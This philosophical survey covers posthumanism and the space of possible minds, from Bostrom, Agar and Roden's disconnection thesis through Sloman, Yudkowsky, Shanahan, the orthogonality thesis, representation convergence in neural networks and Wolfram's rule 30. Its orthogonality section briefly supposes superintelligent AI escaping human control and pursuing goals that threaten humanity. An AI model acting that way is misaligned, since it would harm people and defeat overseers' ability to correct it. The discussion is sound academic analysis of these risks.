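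Bostrom also argues from our ignorance of what posthuman lives could be like. Posthumans could live, think and feel in far more ways than we can, and it would be surprising if all the best ways were in the small part of that range that humans can reach. The larger range presumably also contains more terrible lives, but he claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good.

It is harder to show that the change would be good for the person who undergoes it. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs would gain nothing by turning into Haydn, since he would lose his memories, goals and personality. Bostrom replies that a person could become posthuman without losing these. The case that the person would survive is strongest if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, add new abilities without removing old ones, and leave memories and relationships largely intact.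 Bostrom compares the process to growing up, which changes a child enormously but which nobody considers a misfortune.

Agar disagrees about the value of becoming posthuman. In *Humanity's End* (Agar 2010), he argues that the value of an experience depends on the species of whoever has it. A posthuman life could therefore be excellent for posthumans and still give humans no reason to want it. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) supplies some premises that Agar leaves unstated, including that people should do what promotes or honours their own values. Agar does not oppose every enhancement. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, notes that Agar had earlier defended parents' use of reproductive technology to enhance their children, provided that it widened the range of lives open to them.

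Bostrom's comparison with growing up is a good reply to Agar. A small child may see nothing attractive in an adult's work or friendships, but growing up is still good for the child. Agar can answer that children and adults belong to the same species, but then he has to explain why the boundary between species matters so much. His argument is more convincing against changes that would make people stop caring about what they now love than against gradual additions to their abilities.

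Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" warns that even if some posthuman lives are wonderful, competition may favour other kinds of mind. Uploads could copy themselves quickly, so selection among them could be much faster than biological evolution. In one of his scenarios, uploads improve their performance by replacing one mental function after another with standard modules, until no conscious being remains. In another, the minds that spread do nothing but work, because play, humour and love take time and no longer bring any advantage. In either case, the economy could grow enormously while containing little or nothing that we value.

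Bostrom presented these as possibilities, not forecasts. He thought preventing them would require a *singleton*, a single decision-making body at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or something much worse. The warning also weakens his later reply to the worry about identity. He thought people were most likely to survive as themselves if they freely chose each step, but an upload that must give up another part of its mind or lose its livelihood is hardly choosing freely.

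## Posthumans independent of human society

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, defines posthumans by their independence from human society, whereas Bostrom defines them by their capacities. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden objects that both supporters and critics of enhancement picture our successors as upgraded or degraded versions of ourselves. His own view, *speculative posthumanism*, is only that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. It does not imply that this will happen or that it would be an improvement. Roden considers this view more plausible than the singularity hypothesis because it does not depend on self-improving machines.

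### The wide human and the disconnection thesis

The definition comes from *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013). Roden first widens the idea of descent, because posthumans might be software or synthetic organisms with no biological parents. A *wide descendant* of humans is anything that a technical process produces from a living or nonliving part of the human system, or from an earlier wide descendant.

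He calls that system the *wide human*. It consists of people and the institutions, tools and domestic animals that depend on them. Something is part of the system as long as it needs the system to keep functioning and contributes to it in some way, so phones and toothbrushes are included. People and the rest of the system depend on each other. A financial market would stop without people, and people could not do long division without a number system learned from others. Technology has even changed human bodies, as when dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk.

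According to the *disconnection thesis*, a wide descendant of humans is posthuman if and only if

- it has ceased to belong to the wide human as a result of technical alteration, or
- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

The words "as a result of technical alteration" exclude hermits and escaped pigs, because technology didn't make them independent. The second condition oddly implies that if some robots left human society and their great-grandchildren came back to work in a human factory, the great-grandchildren would still be posthuman.

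### Why no human essence is needed

Roden doubts that there is a human essence, something that all humans must have, such as rationality. Essences play no part in the best scientific explanations of how species arise, and many biologists treat a species as an interbreeding population whose members need not share any defining trait. Many people nonetheless assume that a being could stop being human only by losing such an essence. If there were one, ethics would be easier, because we could judge each route to the posthuman by what it took away.

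Agar uses this idea to define posthumans as enhanced people who no longer interbreed with the rest. Roden thinks reproduction is the wrong barrier, because laboratories can move genes between species and machines do not breed. He keeps the comparison with species but applies it to the wide human, which is a single whole made of parts. Something belongs to the wide human by being part of it, as a branch is part of a tree. A cutting that takes root in another garden is no longer part of the original tree, even though its wood is the same.

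The definition doesn't set a level of intelligence either. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), Roden imagines people who think together in a shared virtual reality, using continuously varying images instead of words. The computer scientist Brian MacLennan has argued that such images could serve some of the functions of grammar, and that one image could encode a program for transforming others. After long use, these people might no longer have beliefs that a sentence could express. They would have lost a central human ability and gained one that we have no name for, so it is hard to call the change an enhancement. If they could no longer take part in our society, and we could no longer take part in theirs, they would have begun to disconnect.

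### Three cases

A bank employee enhanced to be far more intelligent than anyone alive would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's, since she would earn a salary, eat food that others grow and help to run a human institution. The same is true of a superintelligent machine that needs people to supply its chips and electricity. Roden wrote in 2013 that existing AI was not disconnected because people had to build, maintain and power it. The thousands of agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes equations in 2026 still depended on people in this way.

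If a population of machines mined its own metal, built its own replacements and generated its own power on an uninhabited island, it would be posthuman even if no machine in it were as clever as an average engineer. Machines that could survive alone but choose to trade with people are harder to classify. They no longer need the wide human, so by the 2013 account of membership they have left it. But Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, describes a posthuman as something that now acts outside the wide human, which these machines do only in part. He allows that disconnection can come by degrees, so there may be no sharp answer.

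The third case is a feral tool. An example would be small solar-powered robots that build copies of themselves from scrap metal they collect. Some could escape into a desert and go on copying themselves for decades, though they are no more intelligent than insects. If a technical change made this possible, they would meet the 2013 definition. Roden thought beings with less than human capacities were unlikely to disconnect, but he did not rule it out.

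In the 2018 paper he restricts disconnection to agents, because otherwise any phone would become posthuman when people stopped using it. He requires only minimal agency, meaning that an agent maintains itself by exploiting its surroundings, which the robots do. Yet he also writes of "powerful" agents with purposes that humans did not set, and it is debatable whether the robots have power or purposes of their own. If the robots count as posthuman, a posthuman world could contain less intelligence than ours.

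### Transhumanism and critical posthumanism

Roden often has to explain that he is not a transhumanist. Transhumanism is an ethical view that favors extending capacities humanists have always prized, such as reason and creativity. *Transcendent Conformity* therefore calls it "hyper-humanism". Roden's speculative posthumanism is a claim about what could exist, and the posthumans it describes might not share humanist ideals.

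*Critical posthumanism* concerns the present more than the future. Rosi Braidotti (2016) describes it as combining a criticism of the ideal of "Man" as the universal representative of humanity with a criticism of ranking humans above other species. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, argues that a particular conception of the human as an independent, self-governing individual is ending. In her view, this conception fitted, at best, "that fraction of humanity who had the wealth, power and leisure" to think of themselves that way. In a summary of Roden's terms, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies notes that critical posthumanists often scoff at mind uploading. They think it assumes a self that can be separated from its body and surroundings.

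Some of these arguments also count against Roden's view. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that people have always built tools into their thinking, so a world of wired humans is "just one more move in an ancient game". He concludes that we should stop believing in a posthuman future. Roden accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion, because if tools and language have shaped human minds, sufficiently different tools could produce minds of a very different kind. Clark's history shows that past changes did not split the human system, but it doesn't rule out a future change that would.

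*The King of Weird Futures*, Rick Searle's (2015) review of Roden's book, argues that although isolation makes island species diverge, technology now develops quickly and worldwide, so the strangest changes may come from inside the wide human, where the resources are. Roden replied that he had some sympathy with this criticism. It suggests that disconnection is a poor guide to where the largest changes will happen, though it doesn't refute Roden's definition. Under that definition, a society whose members had all changed beyond recognition together would contain no posthumans.

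### Must every agent be like us?

Some philosophers think we already know something about how strange a disconnected being could be. They hold that every agent must meet certain conditions, which humans can discover by reflecting on their own agency. Posthumans would be agents, so they would meet these conditions too. Roden calls this view *bounded* posthumanism. His own *unbounded* posthumanism holds that no condition we can know in advance determines what agents must be like, and that we could settle the matter only by meeting or making posthumans.

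Donald Davidson gives one of the clearest arguments for a bound. He argues that to believe something is to hold it true, which requires understanding that one might be mistaken. That requires the concept of a belief, and nobody can apply this concept to others without a shared language in which to state what they believe. A dog, for example, may know that its master is home. If its master is the president of a bank, Davidson thinks we have no real idea how to settle whether the dog also knows that the president of the bank is home, because it has no speech.

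Robert Brandom reaches a similar conclusion from the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who calls something red is committed to its being coloured, and other speakers keep track of such commitments. In Brandom's view, only beings that can assess one another in this way have thoughts in the full sense. If he or Davidson is right, posthuman agents would have to use language, however odd their bodies were.

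In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden replies to Brandom by questioning where the rules of this practice come from. Creatures without language existed first, so their simple behaviour must somehow have established the first rules. Brandom gives the example of a ticket-taker who makes the ticket an entitlement by letting ticket holders through a door. But opening the door fits many rules, including "ticket holders may enter", "ticket holders born within five miles may enter" and even "nobody may enter", if the ticket-taker is making a mistake. To single out one rule, the ticket-taker would already have to be able to think about rules, which is the ability Brandom set out to explain.

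Brandom could say that the right rule is the one an ideal interpreter would find in the behaviour. Roden replies that this explains little without an account of what kinds of being could be interpreters. The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that Brandom's later work on Hegel can be read as an attempt to address this problem.

The reply weakens the case for a bound but doesn't show that agents could do without language, since a condition can be necessary even if nobody can explain how it first arose. Roden calls the appeal to interpretation unilluminating rather than false. This may be all he needs, because he is only denying that anyone can rule out strange agents in advance. He also points out that if agency depends on language, almost no nonhuman animal is an agent. Davidson and Brandom could answer that animals pursue goals but lack beliefs with definite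 contents. The same might then be true of a posthuman far more capable than we are, and the bound would exclude much less than it first seemed to.

Other philosophers look for the conditions in the structure of experience. Roden objects that some of our experience is "dark", meaning that having it gives us little or no understanding of it. For example, time seems to flow continuously, but our attention and memory are too coarse for us to tell whether it does. Reflection can hardly establish what every possible mind must share if it cannot establish the structure of our own experience.

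Roden's most extreme example is a *hyperplastic* agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. If beliefs and desires depend on physical states but no one can infer them from those states, the agent could never work out what it would believe or want after its next change. Concepts like belief and desire would be useless to it for planning, and Roden concludes that we could not interpret it in those terms either. This conclusion is not justified for most realistic cases, because an agent that wanted to carry out long-term plans would have a good reason to leave parts of itself alone and could learn from experience which changes were safe. Roden grants that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and offers the example as a warning against assuming that all agents resemble us.

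The example also creates a problem for his own definition, which requires posthumans to be agents so that discarded phones do not count. If some agents cannot be recognised as agents, nobody can be sure that a disconnection has happened. In 2018 he accepted this and wrote that the disconnection thesis supplies no criteria for identifying disconnections. The definition still works well enough for beings that visibly repair themselves and pursue goals, but it fails in the extreme cases where unbounded posthumanism is most distinctive.

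### Judging lives that nobody can foresee

If posthumans could be this strange, people may be unable to judge in advance whether posthuman lives would be good. Most ethical systems assume beings that can suffer or make choices. A posthuman with no sense of itself as a continuing subject might not experience its life as going better or worse. But people who develop the technology are partly responsible for what comes of it, so ignoring the possibility of posthumans would be irresponsible. Evaluating posthumans therefore seems both obligatory and impossible, a problem Roden calls the *posthuman impasse*.

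Roden's solution depends on the idea that a disconnection would be *diachronically emergent*, meaning that no one could infer its important features from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Once it had happened, people could study the result and predict similar cases. He therefore concludes that anyone with an interest in evaluating posthumans has an interest in producing them or becoming posthuman.

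An obvious objection is that this experiment might be impossible to undo, and wanting to know the result is not by itself a good reason to run it. Roden considers a version of this objection based on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those whose activities might cause great harm. He answers that the strictest form of the principle would forbid almost every decision about technology, including a decision to give one up, because all of them have uncertain long-term effects. A more reasonable form requires some evidence of danger, and that evidence will not exist until a disconnection is close, just as nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the effects of computers from the work of Boole and Frege on formal logic.

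The review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews endorses this argument and adds that we may already be on the way to creating posthumans without knowing it. But the argument shows only that uncertainty does not justify a total ban on creating posthumans. It is a much weaker argument for creating them. One disconnection might also teach us little about the next, since Roden insists that posthumans could differ greatly in origin and nature.

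Rick Searle complains that Roden's view, which denies foresight about posthumans, offers no help with regulating technologies that might destroy humanity. Some guidance is available even if Roden is right, because people can answer some questions about posthumans without understanding their lives. They can ask whether a population of machines would compete with them for land and energy, and refuse to build it if it would. They can also prefer partial disconnections to complete ones. Roden imagines intermediaries who can think both in sentences and in some posthuman medium, and who could report on posthuman life while still belonging to human society.

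Roden adds that becoming posthuman would change who is entitled to decide and by what standards, so no political vote taken beforehand could settle the matter fairly for everyone it affects. However, parents and governments already make choices for people who do not exist yet, and they usually rely on minimum standards rather than full agreement. Rick Searle proposes the minimum standard that any posthumans we create should suffer less than we do. This rule would be useful for enhanced humans or uploads, but no one would know how to check whether the strangest beings Roden describes were suffering.

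## The space of possible minds

Roden holds that nobody can know in advance what a posthuman would be like. Other writers have said much the same about minds in general, whether or not they descend from people. They picture a *space of possible minds*, which contains all minds that could exist, including human, animal, artificial and alien ones. Minds more intelligent than any human could lie in many parts of this space and might have little in common with each other.

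### Sloman's map of designs

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who asked researchers in a 1984 essay to describe the structure of this space. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy summarises the essay in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). Sloman thought the space had many discontinuities, rather than a neat division between things with minds and things without, or a smooth continuum from the simplest device to a person. For example, a machine either has somewhere to store a goal for later or it doesn't, and making the machine faster will not add that storage.

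Sloman wanted one kind of research to survey what different systems can do and another to explain those abilities by the mechanisms behind them. He described these mechanisms as virtual machines, meaning what the software does rather than the hardware it runs on. Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties that Sloman used to divide up the space. Fourteen are contrasts, such as whether a system can model others, draw logical inferences or delay its goals. If these could vary independently, there would be 16,384 kinds of mind, but they cannot, because a system with nowhere to store a goal cannot delay acting on it. A map of the space would have to show which combinations are possible and what each one requires.

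Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) argues that consciousness cannot mark the boundary of the space of possible minds, because people's ideas about it conflict. A sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and goes downstairs must have seen the clothes, the door handle and the stairs. Most people think that anyone who sees things is conscious, but most also think that anyone who is asleep is unconscious. Sloman would replace the single question of whether something is conscious with many questions about particular abilities.

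Sloman distinguished two kinds of introspection. In a weak sense, nearly all programs introspect, because any program that checks whether two stored values are equal has some information about its own state. A stronger kind requires a part of the system that monitors the other parts while they work, describes what they are doing in general terms ("this problem is hard") and stores the description for later use. The two kinds differ in design, and no gradual increase in the first would produce the second. Sloman admitted that researchers still lacked good concepts for comparing complex designs, or for matching designs to their *niches*, the sets of requirements they meet, and the map of possible minds he had asked for in 1984 did not yet exist.

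### Yudkowsky's nested regions

Yudkowsky draws a simpler map in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on Read the Sequences. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. A region of transhuman minds surrounds the dot. These may be much smarter than us but are still recognisably people. A larger region holds posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the map is minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. All these minds belong to a still larger space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection because it designs complicated things, though it has no mind.

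Yudkowsky thinks two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. People and petunias share some molecular machinery that has hardly changed in two billion years, while two AI designs need not share anything of the kind. He therefore calls "What will AIs do?" a trick question.

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. A trillion bits is about the size of a language model with 62.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Roughly two to the trillionth power minds can be specified in that many bits or fewer, a number with about 301 billion digits. Each of these minds is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, and for a claim that at least one of them does something to be true. Yudkowsky therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

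The argument from the number of possible minds is too strong as it stands, because the number of cases does not matter when a claim follows from logic or physics. For instance, none of these minds has two trillion bits of random text in its specification. Philosophers who set limits on possible minds usually claim this kind of necessity. Davidson, for example, does not generalise from a sample of believers when he argues that believers need language. Yudkowsky complains that some people protect such claims by ruling that any exception is "by definition" not a mind. That is a fair complaint against a bad argument for a limit, but the number of possible minds cannot show that every such argument is bad. The argument from numbers works best against people who imagine themselves in a machine's place and conclude that no intelligent machine would do what they would not.

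### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy tries to prove properties of the space of possible minds. He infers from materialism that accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. He therefore treats minds as programs that show intelligence when run in a physical or virtual body. (The physicist Stephen Wolfram similarly pictures minds as regions within the set of all computations.) Every program is a string of bits and so corresponds to a whole number, which means that one could in principle put all minds in a numbered list.

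Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many possible minds. He assumes that a difference of one fact is enough to make two minds different. Any mind with a favourite number *N* can then be copied with the favourite number changed to *N* + 1, and repeating this produces infinitely many minds. Another of his proofs produces new minds by delaying each step of a mind's thinking by one nanosecond, then two, and so on.

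To generate the list, a computer would go through the whole numbers and test whether each one encodes a mind. Rice's theorem is an obstacle to this test, because it implies that no general procedure can decide such questions about what programs do. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the test, though any limit would presumably misclassify some programs. He also argues that some minds have more possible states than a human mind does, so a human could never fully understand them. This holds if full understanding requires a separate mental state for every state of the other mind, but people understand many machines without tracking every state.

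Materialism alone does not imply that minds are programs, since a materialist could accept Penrose's view of the brain. An infinite number of minds also requires unlimited memory, because favourite numbers eventually become too long to store. Yampolskiy himself suggests that physical limits on computation would determine the largest possible mind, and if minds have a maximum size in bits, there are only finitely many of them.

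More importantly, Yampolskiy's proofs do not support his conclusion about most minds. He expects the study of minds to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting them in charge of humanity. But the favourite-number procedure works just as well on an uploaded person, so with unlimited memory there are also infinitely many humanlike minds. Any two infinite sets drawn from the same numbered list are the same size. "Most" therefore has no meaning here without a way to weight the minds, and Yampolskiy does not give one.

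### Human-likeness and consciousness

In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and DeepMind, asks how consciousness is distributed through Sloman's space. He doubts that human-level intelligence requires consciousness. He also thinks that aspects of consciousness that occur together in people can exist separately. For example, an AI might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer.

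*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a plane with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. An octopus is fairly unlike us but still has some capacity for consciousness. Shanahan expects to find no conscious minds where human-likeness is very low, a region he calls the *void of inscrutability*.

The void follows from a view about language that Shanahan takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Words like "pain" and "aware" get their meaning from public use among beings who share a world, so people can apply them only to something whose behaviour they can follow. Shanahan's test is whether someone could "engineer an encounter" with the thing. A diver can encounter an octopus just by getting into the water. He also imagines that astronauts find a featureless white cube on the Moon, and that scientists discover it contains a simulated world with an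 agent moving about in it. If engineers could put an object into that world and control it, they could get to know the agent, and then it would make sense to discuss whether the agent was conscious. If the agent's behaviour remained unintelligible whatever they did, Shanahan thinks there would be no hidden fact about what it felt.

Nagel and Chalmers would object that a being either has experiences or does not, whatever anyone can find out about it. For them, Shanahan's void would mark a limit of human knowledge, not an absence of conscious minds. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues that some extraterrestrials are probably conscious, and that it would be self-centred to think only beings made of our materials are. This need not contradict Shanahan, because an alien made of strange materials could still behave in ways we can follow. But he thinks the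 void is empty because of his theory of how words work, and someone who rejects that theory has no reason to expect it to be empty.

Language models are hard to place on the plane because a single axis of human-likeness cannot show that a system behaves much as we do but has a very different mechanism. Their conversation is very humanlike, but Shanahan calls what produces it "radically exotic". In his account, a model maintains a set of characters that all fit the conversation so far, rather than playing one fixed character, and a user can rewind to an earlier point and get a different continuation.

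Shanahan concludes that a chatbot that only exchanges text is not yet a candidate for consciousness, because nobody can share a world with it. The underlying model would become a candidate if it were put in a robot, or in a simulated world that people can enter, and pursued its goals flexibly among the objects there. Whether to call it conscious would still be an open question. It would also have developed in the reverse order from an animal, acquiring language before a body.

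### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* states that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If possible minds are plotted on another plane, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, the thesis implies that hardly any regions are empty. Bostrom's examples of goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. The exceptions are combinations that defeat themselves, such as a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to be stupid. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at instrumental reasoning, or finding effective means to an end. A search for the best plan can serve any end, and skill can vary while the end stays the same, as when a chess program plays better or worse but always tries to win.

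Chalmers traces the issue to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that reason does not determine what we value, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and superintelligent machines would presumably be benign. People would also find it harder to fix the machines' values in advance, because later generations of machines might reject those values as irrational.

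Chalmers leans towards Hume. He notes that Kant's kind of rationality may include morality, in which case a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense. But he points out that discussions of AI tend to assume a design that separates goals from reasoning. Such designs are possible, at least in limited systems, but it isn't obvious that people are built that way, that every AI would be, or that this is a good way to build one.

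Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. It concludes that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. Müller and Cannon accept the first premise only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. They accept the second only if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal without questioning it. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

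They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life, so a mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at reaching its goal but threatens no one, and it is hard to see how it could start to consider anything beyond the board.

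This criticism conflates two meanings of "general". A mind may be general because it can achieve goals in many environments, or because it can question the goals themselves. An AI needs the first kind to escape human control. AlphaGo lacks it, but the AI agents of 2026 already work on proofs, programs and websites. An agent could be general in this way and still keep its final goal, in which case both premises would be true in the same sense of "intelligence".

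Müller and Cannon could reply that a mind able to understand human ethics could also apply it to itself. The orthogonality thesis allows for this, since it implies only that some possible minds would reflect and still keep their strange goals. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another, and the sand counter has other desires, such as comfort and company. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have no competing desire to prompt such reflection. Their objection is stronger against the prediction that real AI systems will have fixed and bizarre goals, because these systems may well have many goals that conflict.

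### Which minds will people build?

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the question of which minds are possible from the question of which are likely. Arguments for orthogonality show that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible, but not how probable any pairing is. The name may mislead readers, since "orthogonal" can suggest that intelligence and goals will be statistically independent in the minds people actually make.

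The same gap appears in any argument that AI will probably be alien because most possible minds are. Suppose there are a billion possible designs, of which a thousand are humanlike. If engineers picked a design at random, the chance of getting a humanlike one would be one in a million. If their methods instead made each humanlike design ten million times as likely to result as each of the others, the chance would be about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the chance depends on how people search the space, which can't be learned by counting designs.

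Chalmers thinks emulated brains would probably have the basic values of the people they were copied from, no matter how many strange minds are possible. Machine learning gives designers less control, because they can influence the result only through the system's starting state, the learning algorithm and the rewards.

Designers have also begun to select for humanlike behaviour. *Behaviourism's Revenge* observes that for most of the history of AI, the most impressive machines succeeded by being unlike people. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through more positions than any human could. Developers now train language models to continue human writing, which strongly favours models that behave like human writers, at least in conversation, but does not guarantee that they work like humans inside.

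### Do separately trained networks converge?

Researchers can test part of this by comparing the insides of neural networks. A network turns a picture or a sentence into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, 2026). Under this hypothesis, networks with different designs and training data would come to represent the world in similar ways, even if the space of possible minds includes networks whose representations are unrelated.

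*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a test of this, which measures whether two networks place the same items close together. Suppose a vision network processes a thousand photographs and a language network processes their captions. For each photograph, we list the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly. For its caption, we list the ten other captions that the language network represents most similarly. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Two unrelated networks would score about 1%.

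Better networks had more similar representations. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes good models as resembling one another and bad ones as each failing in their own way. But the highest similarity score Huh and colleagues reported between language and vision models was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. That is far above chance, but well short of a single shared picture of the world.

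Different networks may form similar representations because they learn from data about the same world. Another possible explanation is *simplicity bias*, a tendency of the standard training method to settle on simple solutions, of which there may be few. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what the networks are converging to. It also argues that the models alone probably cannot explain the agreement, since a representation also depends on the test data.

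Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity simply because they are larger. Correcting for this removed most of the convergence in the overall shape of representations, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the measures differed in two ways, because the local ones also looked at relations between items while the overall ones depended on geometry. It argues that the networks share these relations more than they share geometry, and finds the same pattern between video and text.

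*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture, and that training makes them less alike.

The first conclusion seems right. The second is less certain, since untrained networks may look alike only because they have done so little to their input. The hypothesis is also about good and bad trained models, not trained and untrained ones. Still, the result shows that a high similarity score alone is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

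The same paper found that models with similar representations can reason differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species but whose systems for planning and action differ greatly. Researchers have done little to test the planning side. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that work on convergence had mostly covered language and still images, and extends it to systems that predict what happens after an action.

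Networks could also resemble one another without resembling people, so *Brain-Language Model Alignment* looked at brain-imaging studies. If brains and models are approaching the same representation, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. The paper concluded that models and brains may share some abstract structure.

This evidence counts against the idea that every AI will have concepts as foreign to us as Yudkowsky's map allows. It bears much less on orthogonality, because two chess players can see a position the same way and want opposite results. It also comes only from networks trained on text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take, so the networks may be converging on the human record of the world rather than on the world itself. To tell which, researchers would have to compare these networks with others trained on data that no human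 had selected.

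## Limits set by computational irreducibility

Minds with very different concepts would still have to predict the same world. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the mathematical software Mathematica, argues that no mind, however intelligent, has a shortcut for predicting much of that world. Many processes have *computational irreducibility*, which means that in general the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Wolfram came to this view by studying some of the simplest possible programs.

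### Two simple rules

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all change colour at the same time, each following the same rule based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Von Neumann and Ulam invented them in the 1940s. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of the cells on either side. A rule gives the middle cell's next colour for each of the eight possible colour combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number, with 1 for black and 0 for white.

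| Left, middle, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rules differ in only two of the eight outcomes. Under rule 90, a cell is black on the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Under rule 30, it is black if either the left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two cells is black, but not both.

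Rule 90 has a shortcut. Over two steps, a cell's own colour enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so two steps are equivalent to one step of the same rule with neighbours two cells away. The same pattern holds for every power of two, so four steps are equivalent to one step with neighbours four cells away. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) derives this kind of doubling for the related rule 102.

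We can therefore reach step *t* by writing *t* as a sum of powers of two and making one jump for each. If the pattern starts from one black cell at position 0, the black cells at step *t* are at the positions we get by adding or subtracting each of those powers. Six is 4 + 2, so at step 6 the black cells are at −6, −2, 2 and 6. The cell at position *x* is black if (*x* + *t*)/2 is a whole number whose binary form has a 1 only where the binary form of *t* does. At step 1,000,000 this test compares 20 binary digits, whereas running the whole pattern takes about a trillion cell updates.

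This trick fails for rule 30 because the "at least one" in the rule prevents the colours from cancelling. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces regular stripes on the left and an apparently random pattern on the right. The column under the starting cell begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and the sequence passes the standard tests of randomness.

### Is there a shortcut for rule 30?

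In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about this centre column. Does it ever settle into a repeating pattern? Are black and white equally common in the long run? Does finding the *n*th cell always take at least about *n* steps of computation? Wolfram had run the rule for a billion steps without finding a repetition. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of a project that works on them.

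Condrey (2026) made some progress in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proving that no column ever becomes permanently black or white if the pattern starts from a finite number of black cells. Nobody has yet ruled out the next simplest case, a column that ends up alternating between the colours.

Shortcuts do exist near the edges. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives formulas for cells on any fixed diagonal, and once a formula is known, the work grows only with the number of digits in *n*. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, and the formulas get longer, from 105 terms for the 20th diagonal to 64,939 for the 44th. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) examines a shortcut more like the one for rule 90, and shows that any machine that reads the binary digits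 of *n* from the last and outputs the colour of the *n*th cell would need at least 8,191 internal states. For rule 90, two states are enough to compare the digits. A larger machine, or a different kind of shortcut, could still exist.

Even if the answer to Wolfram's third question is yes, a very good shortcut could still exist. Running rule 30 to step *n* takes about *n*² cell updates, so at step 1,000,000 a method that needed only *n* operations would be about a million times faster.

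### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram generalises from such examples in the 2017 essay *A New Kind of Science*, named after his 2002 book. He regards every process, whether in a computer, a storm or a brain, as a computation that turns an input into an output. According to his *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, "above an extremely low threshold, all processes correspond to computations of equivalent sophistication". Irreducibility is supposed to follow because a predictor is also a process. If rule 30 is as sophisticated as any brain or computer, none of them can take a shortcut to its result. Wolfram concedes that the principle "might not be true", and that rule 30 might be doing something fundamentally simpler than a hurricane.

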